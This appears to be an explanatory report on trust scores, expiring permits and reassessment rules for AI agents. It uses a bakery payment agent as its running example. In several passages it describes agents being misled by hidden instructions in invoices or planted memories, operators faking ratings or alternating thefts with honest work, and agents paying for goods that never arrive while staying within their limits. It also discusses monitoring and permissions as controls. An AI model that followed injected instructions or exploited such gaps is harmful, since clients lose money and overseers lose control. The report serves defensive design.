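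Here *n* is the weight of the remaining evidence, and *c* is the confidence that Cairn reports beside the score. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0, so software can tell it apart from an agent with a long record of mediocre work.

Fading scores by calendar time favours busy agents. Under Cairn's formula, an agent that receives 100 perfect ratings a day settles at about 0.99. An equally good agent with one perfect rating a day never gets above about 0.72, because its evidence fades almost as fast as it arrives. The lower score correctly reflects weaker evidence, but a client who sorts agents by score would always choose the busy one, which adds to the incumbent's advantage. A half-life of several months would suit rarely used agents better, but the score would take longer to reveal a bad update.

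A third kind of fading starts only when an agent stops working. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, an Internet-Draft by an individual, proposes separate scores for five habits:

- whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results
- whether it asks for human help at the right moments
- whether it finishes its tasks
- whether it avoids decisions that it later has to reverse
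- whether it adapts after a refusal

Each score starts at a baseline of 0.5 and drifts back towards it when no new results arrive, with a half-life of 30 to 60 days. In the draft's invented example, an agent's score for asking for help has a half-life of 45 days, so it falls from 0.88 to 0.69 after 45 days without new results.

The draft requires only that the gap between a score and the baseline shrink by at least half within each half-life, and it leaves the formula open. In the same example, the score for finishing tasks falls from 0.87 to 0.685 over 45 days, although steady halving every 30 days would give 0.63. Two marketplaces could therefore both follow the draft and publish different scores for the same conduct. Sato reports no tests.

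An idle program should be trusted less because its operator may have changed it, or because the banks and websites it deals with may have changed. It doesn't get out of practice as a surgeon might, so idleness makes its quality less certain but is no reason to assume that it has become mediocre. Inactivity decay also doesn't lower the score of the agent with the bad update, because that agent never stopped working. Sato's scores would have to reflect the update through the agent's new failures and any limit on how far back the calculation looks.

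*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) separates uncertainty from quality more clearly. It proposes a system in which AI agents vote on what to accept into a shared knowledge base, and the votes of agents with better records count more. Each agent's record has a positive total and a negative total, both starting at 1, and its score is the positive share of the two combined. When an agent is idle, both totals shrink by the same proportion. For example, an agent with totals of 90 and 10 has a score of 0.90. After 100 idle rounds at the paper's rate of 1% per round, the totals are about 33 and 4, and the score is still 0.90.

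As written, this decay leaves an idle agent's score unchanged. The formula for voting weight uses the score, not the size of the totals behind it, so the part of the agent's vote that depends on the score doesn't change either, although Johnson says inactive agents lose influence. The decay does make the score more sensitive to the next result. After 500 idle rounds, a single failure would take the agent's score from 0.90 to 0.36, because even the two starting points have decayed almost to zero. Cairn avoids such jumps by shrinking only the evidence above its starting values.

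Johnson tested the voting system in a simulation with 100 simple programs of seven types, including honest, lazy and malicious ones. When 40% of the agents were honest, 82.6% of the items the system accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a plain majority vote. When only 25% were honest, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Removing the reputation weights lowered the system's results by 3.2 and 6.9 percentage points respectively. Johnson never switched off the decay by itself or tried other rates, so these results support weighting votes by reputation but don't show whether fading helps.

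### Can offenders wait out a bad record?

The main objection to fading is that it also erases misconduct. Jøsang and Ismail let some results count for more than others, such as those from higher-value transactions, so a marketplace could treat a large theft as 50 failures. With a fading factor of 0.95, the theft would lower the score of an agent with a perfect record from 0.955 to 0.28, but the score would be above 0.9 again after 71 successful jobs.

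Those jobs might be fake. At the median fee for a rating on the Base blockchain, an operator could post 71 false ratings for about 19 cents. Weighting each result by the money involved would make faking more expensive, because tiny jobs would barely reduce the theft's effect on the score.

If scores fade with calendar time, an offender can improve a bad score by waiting. Under Cairn's formula, an agent that had been receiving 100 of the worst possible ratings a day would recover to 0.49 after a month without any. But confidence in that score would be only 0.12, and by default Cairn doesn't recommend agents with confidence below 0.3. A directory that displayed the score without the confidence would lose this protection. Even with it, an offender who waits a month gets much the same treatment as an honest newcomer.

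Two rules in Sato's draft contradict each other. The first allows a score to rise only when new results arrive. The second makes a score below the baseline drift up towards it, so an agent with a score of 0.2 can raise its score just by waiting.

Under Johnson's formula, waiting alone doesn't improve a bad score, but it makes the score easy to raise. After 500 idle rounds, one success would lift an agent's score from 0.10 to 0.64.

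**Slower fading for failures.** A marketplace could let successes fade quickly and failures slowly, although none of these designs does. If successes faded with a factor of 0.95 and failures with 0.99, the agent that committed the theft would need about 361 good jobs to bring its score back above 0.9, instead of 71.

If every failure faded more slowly than successes, the score would no longer estimate how often an agent succeeds. An honest agent that succeeds 95% of the time would settle at about 0.77, because its occasional failures would accumulate while its successes faded. It makes more sense to keep ordinary failures in the main score and give proven theft a separate count that fades more slowly.

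If a marketplace resets an agent's record whenever the agent's configuration changes, the score can fade more slowly, because old results no longer need to be discounted quickly in case somebody has replaced the agent's parts. Proven thefts should still stay on the operator's record.

### Building trust in order to spend it again

Fading can also make repeated theft worthwhile. Suppose an operator steals once, does 71 honest jobs for less demanding clients, steals again as soon as the score is back above 0.9, and keeps repeating this. If each theft counts as 50 failures, a fading score with a factor of 0.95 recovers almost as quickly every time. A permanent score that started with 1,000 successes would still be above 0.9 after the second theft, but the third would lower it to 0.88, and another 71 good jobs would not bring it back above 0.9.

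When past behavior fades from a score sooner, the agent's operator loses less after each theft, so the system also needs a lower limit on what the agent can take or a larger stake.

The closest test is a simulation by Chard and colleagues, in which agents chose one another for jobs and then rated the results. Some agents answered correctly at first and then turned permanently bad. Cairn's method detected 95% of them before the simulation ended, and the rest in longer runs. When agents with higher scores were more likely to get work, detected agents got little of it, so their bad ratings faded. Other agents then began to use them again, got bad results and gave them new bad ratings.

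In this simulation, fading meant that bad agents were repeatedly given another chance instead of staying excluded, and each time somebody got a bad result. The agents that turned bad never behaved well again, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an operator deliberately rebuilt a good record between thefts.

Refusing to use low-rated agents made persistent liars much harder to detect. Chard and colleagues measured how well the scores identified these liars, on a scale where 1 means identifying all of them and no other agents. Accuracy was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when a higher score only improved an agent's chances of being chosen. It fell to 0.07 when agents used only partners with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2, because the liars stopped getting the jobs that would have produced more evidence against them.

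### A lasting log behind a temporary score

Jøsang and Ismail designed their update so that nobody has to keep old ratings, since the two running totals are enough to calculate the next score. Discarding the old ratings saves storage, but without them nobody can try a different forgetting factor or notice that an agent has stolen three times.

Cairn keeps every rating in a log that only accepts additions, and calculates its scores from it. Replaying the log reproduces the scores exactly, so the developers can test a new formula on old data before they adopt it. Sato's draft also treats the score as a temporary copy, and requires marketplaces to be able to rebuild it from a permanent record of the agent's sessions.

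Neither design sets a deadline for deleting old entries. Chard and colleagues give no deletion rule for the log. Sato requires only that whoever runs the system document how long it keeps the scores and their update history, and erase personal data on request. A three-day half-life therefore limits how long a rating affects Cairn's score, but the rating itself may stay on record. This leaves the problem of old complaints unsolved for an operator who is an identifiable person.

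A log protects clients only if somebody checks it. For the repeated thefts, an automatic rule could search the log for proven thefts by the same operator and make the penalty for each new one fade half as fast as the last. A single old offence would still fade from the score, but the score would recover more slowly after each repeat offence.

Leaving the search to clients is less reliable. When an agent describes a task, Cairn compares the description with the reasons that raters gave and returns tools or data sources that others have used for similar work. Chard and colleagues tested this with 894 past tasks. For tools and sources with mostly bad ratings, the right one appeared among the first five results 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the others, because reports of failure resembled the task descriptions less closely. A client who searches the log and finds no complaints may have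 missed them, so a marketplace should show serious incidents next to the score.

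## How can permission be tied to a version, a task and an expiry date?

A client can give an agent a permit that covers one configuration and one task, caps the money at risk and expires after a fixed time. The permit is *version-bound*, meaning it is valid only for the stated configuration, and *context-bound*, meaning it is valid only for stated tasks, users or conditions. The client then has to decide only what the agent may do now, not how far to trust it in general.

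Liebig's *Trust Doesn't Automatically Transfer Authority* illustrates the difference with a vibrating pump. An engineer asks an agent to find the cause, and the agent calls in a specialist agent known to be good at reading vibration data. The specialist needs the data, the type of equipment and some of the pump's history. However good its record is, it doesn't need the engineer's work orders or the power to request a repair. Liebig suggests that authority may belong to the transaction more than to the agent.

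### One permit from issue to expiry

Suppose you run a bakery and want an agent to pay your suppliers. At 9:00 on Monday your bank issues the agent a permit with these terms:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The one with fingerprint 7f3a… |
| Operator | A payment company, under its registered name |
| Task | Pay the 12 suppliers on your list |
| Limits | €500 per payment, €2,000 per day |
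| Valid | Monday 9:00 to Tuesday 9:00 |

The *fingerprint* is a short code that a program computes from the agent's files. Changing even one character in those files produces a different code.

For each payment request, the bank checks that the permit is genuine and still valid, that the agent is running the named configuration for the named operator, that the supplier's account is on your list, and that the amount is within both limits. An ordinary program makes these checks, so nobody can persuade it to make an exception as they might with a language model.

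At 11:00 the agent asks to pay the flour mill €480, and the bank sends the money. At noon it asks to pay €620 for an oven repair, and the bank refuses and contacts you. The agent could have split the bill into two payments of €310, which the bank would have allowed. The daily limit therefore protects you more reliably than the limit on each payment.

At 15:00 the operator installs a new model. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the bank refuses the next payment even though the permit has 18 hours left. You might then issue a smaller permit, for €50 per payment and €200 per day, until you have evidence about the new model. If the operator hadn't changed anything, the permit would have expired on Tuesday morning without anyone cancelling it.

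The limits also cap what you can lose, which a trust score of 0.93 doesn't do. Even a thief who stole the permit and got past the configuration check could move only €2,000 a day, and only to suppliers on your list. If the permit never expired, a theft that went unnoticed for 30 days could cost €60,000. If hidden instructions in an invoice convinced the agent that the mill had a new bank account, the bank would refuse to pay it, because the account wouldn't be on the list and the agent can't edit the list.

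This permit's limit should cover any 24-hour period. If the bank started a new count at midnight, the permit would allow €2,000 on Monday evening and another €2,000 early on Tuesday. The limit protects each client separately, so a dishonest operator with permits from many businesses could still misdirect a large total.

### Tokens that can only get weaker

The bank could issue the permit as a *token*, a piece of data that software presents with each request. Many websites use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that contains its own restrictions, called *caveats*. The service accepts a request only if the request satisfies every caveat.

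Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the tag to the key. The bank starts with its own secret key and a random permit number, then uses each tag as the key for the next:

tag 0 = HMAC(bank's key, permit number)

tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "at most €500 per payment")

tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "expires Tuesday 9:00")

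The agent receives the permit number, the caveats and the last tag. It can add a caveat by using that last tag as the key for another step, but it can't remove one because that would require an earlier tag, which it doesn't have. The bank knows the first key, so it can recompute the whole chain and check whether the last tag matches.

Your agent could therefore hire a second agent to pay the flour mill. Without contacting the bank first, it could give the second agent a copy of the permit with two more caveats, "only the flour mill" and "at most €100 per payment". A hacker who took over the second agent could make only payments that met these limits.

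A caveat can't enforce the daily limit by itself, because it applies to one request at a time and can't keep a running total. The bank has to keep that total, and it should count all payments under the same permit number together. If it counted each copy of the permit separately, ten copies would allow €20,000 a day.

A caveat can also require recent proof from another service. For example, the bank might accept the permit only if that service has confirmed within the last minute that the agent still runs the named configuration.

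In the basic design, only the service that holds the first key can check a macaroon, although Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this. Madden (2024) also cautions that macaroons have no formal standard and that few people like the software library that serves as one in practice.

### Who is acting, and for whom?

A bank also needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to show this with three signed tokens. The design is based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that let people log in to one service through another and give apps limited access to their accounts. The first token identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can list its abilities and limitations. With the third, the *delegation token*, the user authorises the agent to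 do certain things. This token refers to the other two and should include an expiry time or a way to cancel it.

South and colleagues give a medical example of why an agent's limitations matter. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as able to do whatever the doctor can. The patient's records therefore include a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it didn't use all the available information. If the agent's token had listed the limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

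South and colleagues also consider how users should express permissions. Ordinary language is easy to write, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings. They recommend having a language model translate the user's instructions into strict rules about files, accounts and other resources, which the user then approves. For example, "Pay our usual suppliers" would become a list of 12 account numbers. The user might miss a mistake in the translation, and they leave tests of the translation's reliability to future work.

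*AI Identity* (2026) argues that ordinary OAuth doesn't suit agents well because it assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once, from the user to an app. If developers use it without changes, an agent may reuse its user's token or hold a broad key that never expires. A partial remedy is to store the real credentials in a vault and give the agent only a reference to them. A stolen reference is useless elsewhere, and the vault can cancel it at any time.

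If your agent delegates a task to a second agent, and that one delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the permission back to you. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of OpenID Connect, would make services check the whole chain of delegation and forbid agents from passing on more authority than they have. It recommends time limits but doesn't require them.

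Liebig notes that NIST, the US standards agency, is studying how to identify, authorise and audit software and AI agents and hold them accountable. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he says that an agent making payments should have a verifiable identity and a defined scope, and that a real person should be able to withdraw its authority at any time. A service could meet all three requirements and still let an agent keep its permissions after a change of model.

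### Proving which version is running

A fingerprint protects the bank only if it matches the configuration the agent is running. A dishonest operator could install a new model and keep sending the old fingerprint. *Remote attestation* makes this harder. Special hardware measures the software loaded into a protected part of a computer and signs the result, which the bank can check from a distance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends such a check before a client gives an agent sensitive data.

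Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it behaves well. If an agent uses a model on another company's servers, the operator's hardware can't measure that model, so the bank would need a signed statement from the model's provider or would have to take the provider's version number on trust.

In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) promotes the Agent Name Service, an open standard modelled on the internet's domain names. It is meant to let businesses check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether its software or owner has changed. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which contributed to the standard.

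One of his examples shows why a permit should name the operator as well as the configuration. A company uses an AI agent to compare suppliers. One supplier buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend that supplier's products. If the supplier did this through the data the agent reads, the fingerprint would stay the same, but a permit that named the old operator would stop working, provided the register showed the sale.

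### Why not just cancel a bad permit?

A bank could issue permits with no expiry date and cancel them when something goes wrong. The web's security system has long used both cancellation and expiry, and the people who run it have decided to rely more on expiry. When you open a secure website, your browser checks a certificate that links the site's cryptographic key to its domain name. The certificate expires on a fixed date, but the company that issued it can also *revoke* it, or cancel it early.

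In April 2025, certificate issuers and browser makers voted to cut the maximum life of a TLS certificate from 398 days to 47 (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted in favour, as did 25 of the 30 issuers that voted. The other five abstained. The limit falls to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029 (Davidson, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, 2025).

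The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as time passes. Revocation is meant to cancel certificates that have become wrong, but it works only if the issuer acts and the browser receives the update. Issuers have to revoke some certificates within 24 hours and don't always do so, and the services that tell browsers about revoked certificates can be slow or fail to respond. A browser can read the expiry date from the certificate itself, without contacting any such service.

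If a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life, half of that life remains on average. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate, about 24 days for a 47-day one, and 12 hours for the bakery's permit.

The ballot also limits the age of the evidence behind a certificate. By 2029, an issuer may rely on a check of who controls a domain for only 10 days, down from 398. The check behind a certificate will therefore be no more than about 57 days old when the certificate expires. An agent's permit needs a similar limit, because otherwise a bank could renew it every morning based on a two-year-old safety test. Hood's 30-second rule for payment scores has no such limit.

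TWCA, one of the issuers that abstained, accepted that shorter certificate lifetimes reduce risk but thought the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic, because nobody could show users how dangerous 100 days would be. Its statement, reproduced in Helme's *shorter certificates are coming*, also expressed a fear that websites unable to automate renewals might give up encryption. At a meeting two months before the vote, one participant had argued that automatic renewal fails far less often than people do, according to minutes from the CA/Browser Forum (2025). Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the ballot, said at the same meeting that each reduction brings the same kind of benefit to more certificates, and that 47 days isn't a special threshold.

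There is no special reason to choose 24 hours for an agent's permit either. Macaroons take so little computation to create that each one can expire within seconds. SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs inside a company's systems, uses short-lived credentials that software can renew automatically.

The comparison with certificates is limited, however, because a computer can check by itself whether someone still controls a domain, but it can't decide whether you still want an agent to pay your suppliers. A valid certificate doesn't show that a site is honest, since a fraudster can get one for a domain he controls. Likewise, a valid permit is weak evidence that an agent will use its authority well.

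### Letting authority grow with the record

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind published in February 2026, combines limited permissions with reputation. It leaves each client to set its own threshold for trust and considers three ways to keep an agent's public record:

- a permanent ledger of finished jobs, which an agent could exploit by accepting only easy work
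- a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a particular skill or field
- measures of how the agent works, such as how clearly it explains its reasoning and whether it follows safety rules

The clearest alternative to a universal score is a portfolio of credentials and signed receipts. A client who needs a contract translated could search for agents with a credential in legal translation from an organisation the client respects. After each job, the client would sign a receipt naming the agent, the task, the date and the specification the work met. The next client could then see what the agent did and who vouches for it, which a score of 0.93 doesn't show.

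But the receipt in the paper's example doesn't name the agent's configuration, and it goes into a permanent log. After the agent's model changes, the receipt would mislead clients in the same way as an old rating on ERC-8004. Adding the fingerprint to each receipt would fix this.

Tomašev and colleagues want clients and agents to agree before the work starts on how to check the result. If a task is too vague to check, the client should split it until each part has a suitable test. For work that is hard to judge, the agent would also put up a stake, and a panel would settle disputes. An agent that hires others would remain responsible to its own client for their work.

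The permissions depend on what could go wrong. For routine jobs that are easy to undo, an agent could hold a standing permission based on its membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a reputation score above some threshold. For dangerous jobs, such as those involving critical infrastructure, it would get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. An agent that delegates part of a job could pass on only the permissions that part needs. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using tokens based on macaroons to limit permissions in this way.

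*Graduated authority* links an agent's permissions to its reputation. Agents with little trust face spending caps and compulsory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. If an agent's score drops suddenly, or if monitoring software detects suspicious behaviour, the system immediately cancels the agent's active permissions and any it has passed on.

Existing protocols support only parts of this design. MCP, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, has no built-in way to give an agent read-only access to a tool. Google's AP2 payment protocol lets a user sign a spending mandate that caps the possible loss, but it can't check the quality of the work or recover money after a bad job. Tomašev and colleagues sketch additions to such protocols but don't test them.

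### Does graduated authority bring back the trust score?

Graduated authority brings back a trust score, because a score can both grant standing permissions and end them. An operator who fakes a good reputation would get looser limits. A competitor could file false complaints to shut an agent down mid-job, and Tomašev and colleagues list this kind of sabotage as a threat. On Base, a single absurd rating costing a fraction of a cent could trigger a cut-off based on the raw average.

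Defenders of trust scores can answer that somebody has to choose the limits, and an agent's past conduct is relevant evidence. Watching an agent with 3,000 clean transfers as closely as a newcomer would waste time that people could spend on riskier work. Tomašev and colleagues make this argument when they say that trust reduces the effort needed for monitoring, but they don't let a high score alone give an agent access to the most dangerous systems.

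This answer is convincing if you set a spending limit that stays fixed whatever the agent's reputation. You might start the bakery's agent at €50 per payment and allow €500 after a month without mistakes, but never more than €2,000 a day, because you can't afford to lose more. A fake record could help an agent reach that limit sooner, but your maximum daily loss would stay the same.

The answer is less convincing for the promise of minimal intervention, because the agents with the best reputations may have the most to gain from a theft. It may be safe to supervise routine payments less closely, but a good record is a poor reason to stop checking large ones.

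The bank should also respond differently to a sudden fall in a score than to a proven theft. After a sudden fall, it could pause new payments until a person has looked at the complaints. That would limit the damage if the complaints were true, and cause only a short interruption if a competitor had invented them.

### Where permits fail

The main difficulty with version-bound permits, as with reputation resets, is deciding what counts as a change. If the fingerprint covers the agent's memory, the permit stops working as soon as the agent makes a note of its first payment, but if memory is left out, the bank won't notice when an attacker plants a false memory. One compromise is to fix the model, instructions and tools and let the memory change, but store anything that confers authority, such as the list of suppliers, where the agent can't edit it.

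Ignoring small edits to the instructions would be convenient but risky, because a small edit can change an agent's behavior. In the AISI tests, adding a single sentence prevented most of the out-of-bounds attacks. But if every edit counts as a new version, an operator may put off a security fix that would interrupt the agent's work until clients issue new permits.

Short permits can also tire the people who approve them. A business with ten agents and 24-hour permits would have to renew permits 3,650 times a year. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users grant permissions without reading them properly, and Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar danger for people who oversee agents. Neither group measures how soon this happens.

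Software could renew a permit automatically when nothing has changed and ask for your approval only for a new supplier, a higher limit or a different fingerprint. But a permit that renews itself forever is a permanent permission with a daily check, so automatic renewal needs its own end date, perhaps after three months, when you would have to decide again whether you want the agent to do the job.

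The last problem is that the agent can do harm without exceeding its limits. It could pay the flour mill €490 for flour that never arrived, and the payment would pass every check. At €2,000 a day, such losses could reach €730,000 in a year. A limit closer to the bakery's real spending would help, as would a rule that the bank pays an invoice only if it matches a delivery note.

The bank's records may not show what went wrong, either. Renee Davis argues in SiliconANGLE's *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026) that ordinary security logs can show who had permission and that a transaction took place, but not necessarily which instructions and data led to it. To tell whether the agent was deceived or the operator was dishonest, an investigator would need the invoice the agent read and the instructions it was following, so the operator should have to keep both. Someone at the bakery would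 still have to compare the payments with the deliveries to discover any missing flour.

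## When should an agent be assessed again?

An agent needs a new assessment when the last one has expired, when its operator has changed it in a way that could affect the result, or when it has caused serious harm. A bank's computer can check an agent's permit and configuration fingerprint at every payment, but these checks don't show whether the agent does its job well. Somebody independent of the operator has to test that, and because tests take time and money, each result has to stay valid for a while.

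### A date, a change or an incident

Suppose an outside tester examines the bakery's payment agent in January. The agent pays 990 of 1,000 test invoices correctly, and the tester issues a certificate. In April the operator installs a new model. In July criminals invent a new way to hide instructions in invoices. In September a client notices that the agent sometimes pays the same bill twice. It has had this fault since January, but the test didn't cover it.

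A rule based on changes would require a new test when the agent got a new model in April, and a rule based on incidents would require one after the double payments in September. Unlike either of these rules, an expiry date would make someone test the agent against July's new attack before it succeeded, even though the agent hadn't changed and nothing had gone wrong yet.

Each trigger for reassessment is weak by itself. If an agent is tested once a year and its operator changes the model at a random time, the new configuration runs untested for six months on average. A change trigger works only if somebody notices and reports the change, and an incident trigger takes effect only after someone has been harmed.

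The threshold for an incident also matters, because even good agents sometimes fail. Suppose a marketplace orders a new assessment whenever an agent fails at least three of its last 20 transfers. An agent whose failure rate has risen to 20% would be reassessed after about 79% of batches of 20, but an agent that fails only 5% of the time would still be reassessed after about 8% of them. With 100 such reliable agents each doing 20 transfers a day, the marketplace would order about eight needless assessments daily. A better rule would let ordinary failures lower the score and reserve new assessments for proven theft, large losses or recurring faults.

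### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which also contains the ban on social scoring, has rules on repeat assessment for *high-risk* systems. These systems fall into two groups. Annex I systems are products such as medical devices, or safety components of such products, that need an outside assessment under EU product law. Annex III systems serve listed purposes in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and critical infrastructure. An agent that pays a bakery's suppliers probably belongs to neither group.

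Few Annex III systems need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation officially permitted to assess products. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers (the companies that put systems on the market) assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas. Notified bodies are involved only in the eighth, biometrics, where a provider may still assess itself if it has fully applied the official standards.

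Annex I systems follow the procedure for the product they belong to. Some product laws let manufacturers do without an outside assessor if they follow official standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, keeps that option for manufacturers if the standards they follow also cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

A certificate from a notified body lasts at most five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, but each one requires a re-assessment. A notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline the body sets.

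An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk but needs no certificate, so Article 44 sets no expiry date for its assessment. Its provider must still reassess it after a *substantial modification*. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as a change made after the system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. So for most Annex III systems, the provider both decides whether a change is substantial and carries out the new assessment.

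Under Articles 43 and 44 of the Act, a serious incident doesn't automatically require a new assessment, although it could lead a notified body to find that a system no longer meets the requirements. The Act counts an event as a serious incident if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition leaves out near misses. If an agent tried to empty a client's account and the bank blocked it, the attempt wouldn't count because it caused none of these harms, but other clients would want the agent tested.

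None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore sell an old, unassessed system for years as long as it didn't significantly change the design, while a competitor that made significant design improvements to its system would have to assess it.

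### When is a change substantial?

For many ordinary updates, it is unclear whether the legal definition applies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), published by the European regulation think tank CERRE, works through several examples. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the paper's series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content.

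In one example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE thinks this would probably be a substantial modification if the initial assessment hadn't anticipated it. The answer is less clear if the retailer does only one of the following:

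- uses the system for all its vacancies
- retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist

It is also unclear whether a system must be assessed again when the vendor replaces its AI model with a newer version that changes its accuracy considerably. Under the Act, the answer depends largely on what the provider wrote in the initial assessment. A provider that describes its future updates broadly may avoid repeat assessments, which gives it a reason to describe them as broadly as the assessor will accept.

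CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that can affect risk, including changes to the model, the tools and instructions around it, and safeguards such as filters. Its list also includes changes in who supervises the system, which would not show up in a fingerprint of the agent's files. If the bakery's operator dismissed the two employees who reviewed unusual payments, clients would be less safe even though the configuration was the same.

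A change to one AI system can also affect another that is itself unchanged. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about the patient's condition. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, following a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system may now receive estimates outside the range its own provider tested, so it could perform worse. An agent that hires other agents has the same problem, and its assessor would need to know which agents it relies on.

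General-purpose agents are harder to fit into this scheme because they often have no initial assessment to compare a change against. CERRE also asks who would be responsible if such an agent, while pursuing a broader goal, started doing high-risk work nobody had assigned it. The Act's rules depend mainly on the purpose a company intended.

### Approving changes before they happen

An assessor can avoid some repeat work by approving future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer describes certain changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. Under a similar exception in the AI Act, a system that keeps learning after release doesn't need a new assessment for changes that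 the provider determined in advance and documented.

For the bakery's agent, a plan might let the operator install a newer version of the same model if it first passes a test on 1,000 invoices. The new version would have to pay at least 985 correctly and ignore the hidden instructions in all 100 invoices that contain them. If it failed, the operator would keep the old version and ask for a full assessment.

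Such a plan depends on its tests, which people choose before they know what the next model can do. A plan written for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed AISI's break-in test, might reasonably have left out break-ins. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at them, could then have passed every test in the plan. A plan should therefore stop applying when a new model shows a dangerous ability that the old one lacked, and somebody has to look for such abilities.

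### Certificates for autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates for how independently an agent acts. It defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1 the user operates the agent, at level 2 the user collaborates with it, and at level 3 the user advises it. At level 4 the user only approves important actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. At level 5 the user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch.

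An *autonomy certificate* would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, instructions and tools in a given environment. The developer would send a working copy of the agent to an outside body, along with evidence that it stays at or below the level claimed. That body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which other agents and developers could read.

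To find the right level, testers would set a target, such as completing 90% of a set of tasks, and let the agent try without help. If it reached the target, it would count as level 5. If not, a person or another AI agent would offer approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent succeeded. Identifying a level 1 agent this way could take five rounds, so testers might start from the level they expect.

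A change to the agent's specifications or its environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, if the bakery's agent gained a tool for editing the supplier list, it would face new situations where it should ask for approval. The developer would then have to repeat the procedure, although the outside body could speed it up for minor updates. Renewal depends on changes rather than a date, so an unchanged agent could keep its certificate while criminals developed new attacks.

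A client would also learn little from the certificate about the quality of the agent's work. A level 4 agent might ask for approval whenever it should and still get the payment amounts wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest the certificate as one possible use of their levels and don't report a trial of it.

### Annual audits and quarterly attacks

In the United States, Illinois SB 315 requires annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. An audit may reveal careless safety practices behind a model that thousands of agents run on. But it doesn't test the instructions, tools and memory that each operator adds, so a client would still need evidence about the agent itself.

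AIUC-1 is a standard for agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group whose registry can list AIUC-1 certifications, says compliance requires quarterly *red-teaming* (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. More frequent red-teaming is sensible because attack methods probably change faster than a company's written policies.

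The company certifies, audits and insures agents. It can sell more certifications if the standard is easy to pass, but it also loses money if an agent it both certified and insured causes damage. A client should ask which model and tools the latest quarterly test covered, because the operator could have replaced either the day after the test.

### How fast do models change?

Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the lead on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change many times during the longest gaps between scheduled assessments.

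| Scheduled assessment | Longest gap | Seven-week periods in that gap |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 red-teaming | 3 months | About 2 |
| AIUC-1 review of controls | 1 year | About 7 |
| Illinois audits of large developers | 1 year | About 7 |
| EU certificate, Annex III | 4 years | About 30 |
| EU certificate, Annex I | 5 years | About 37 |

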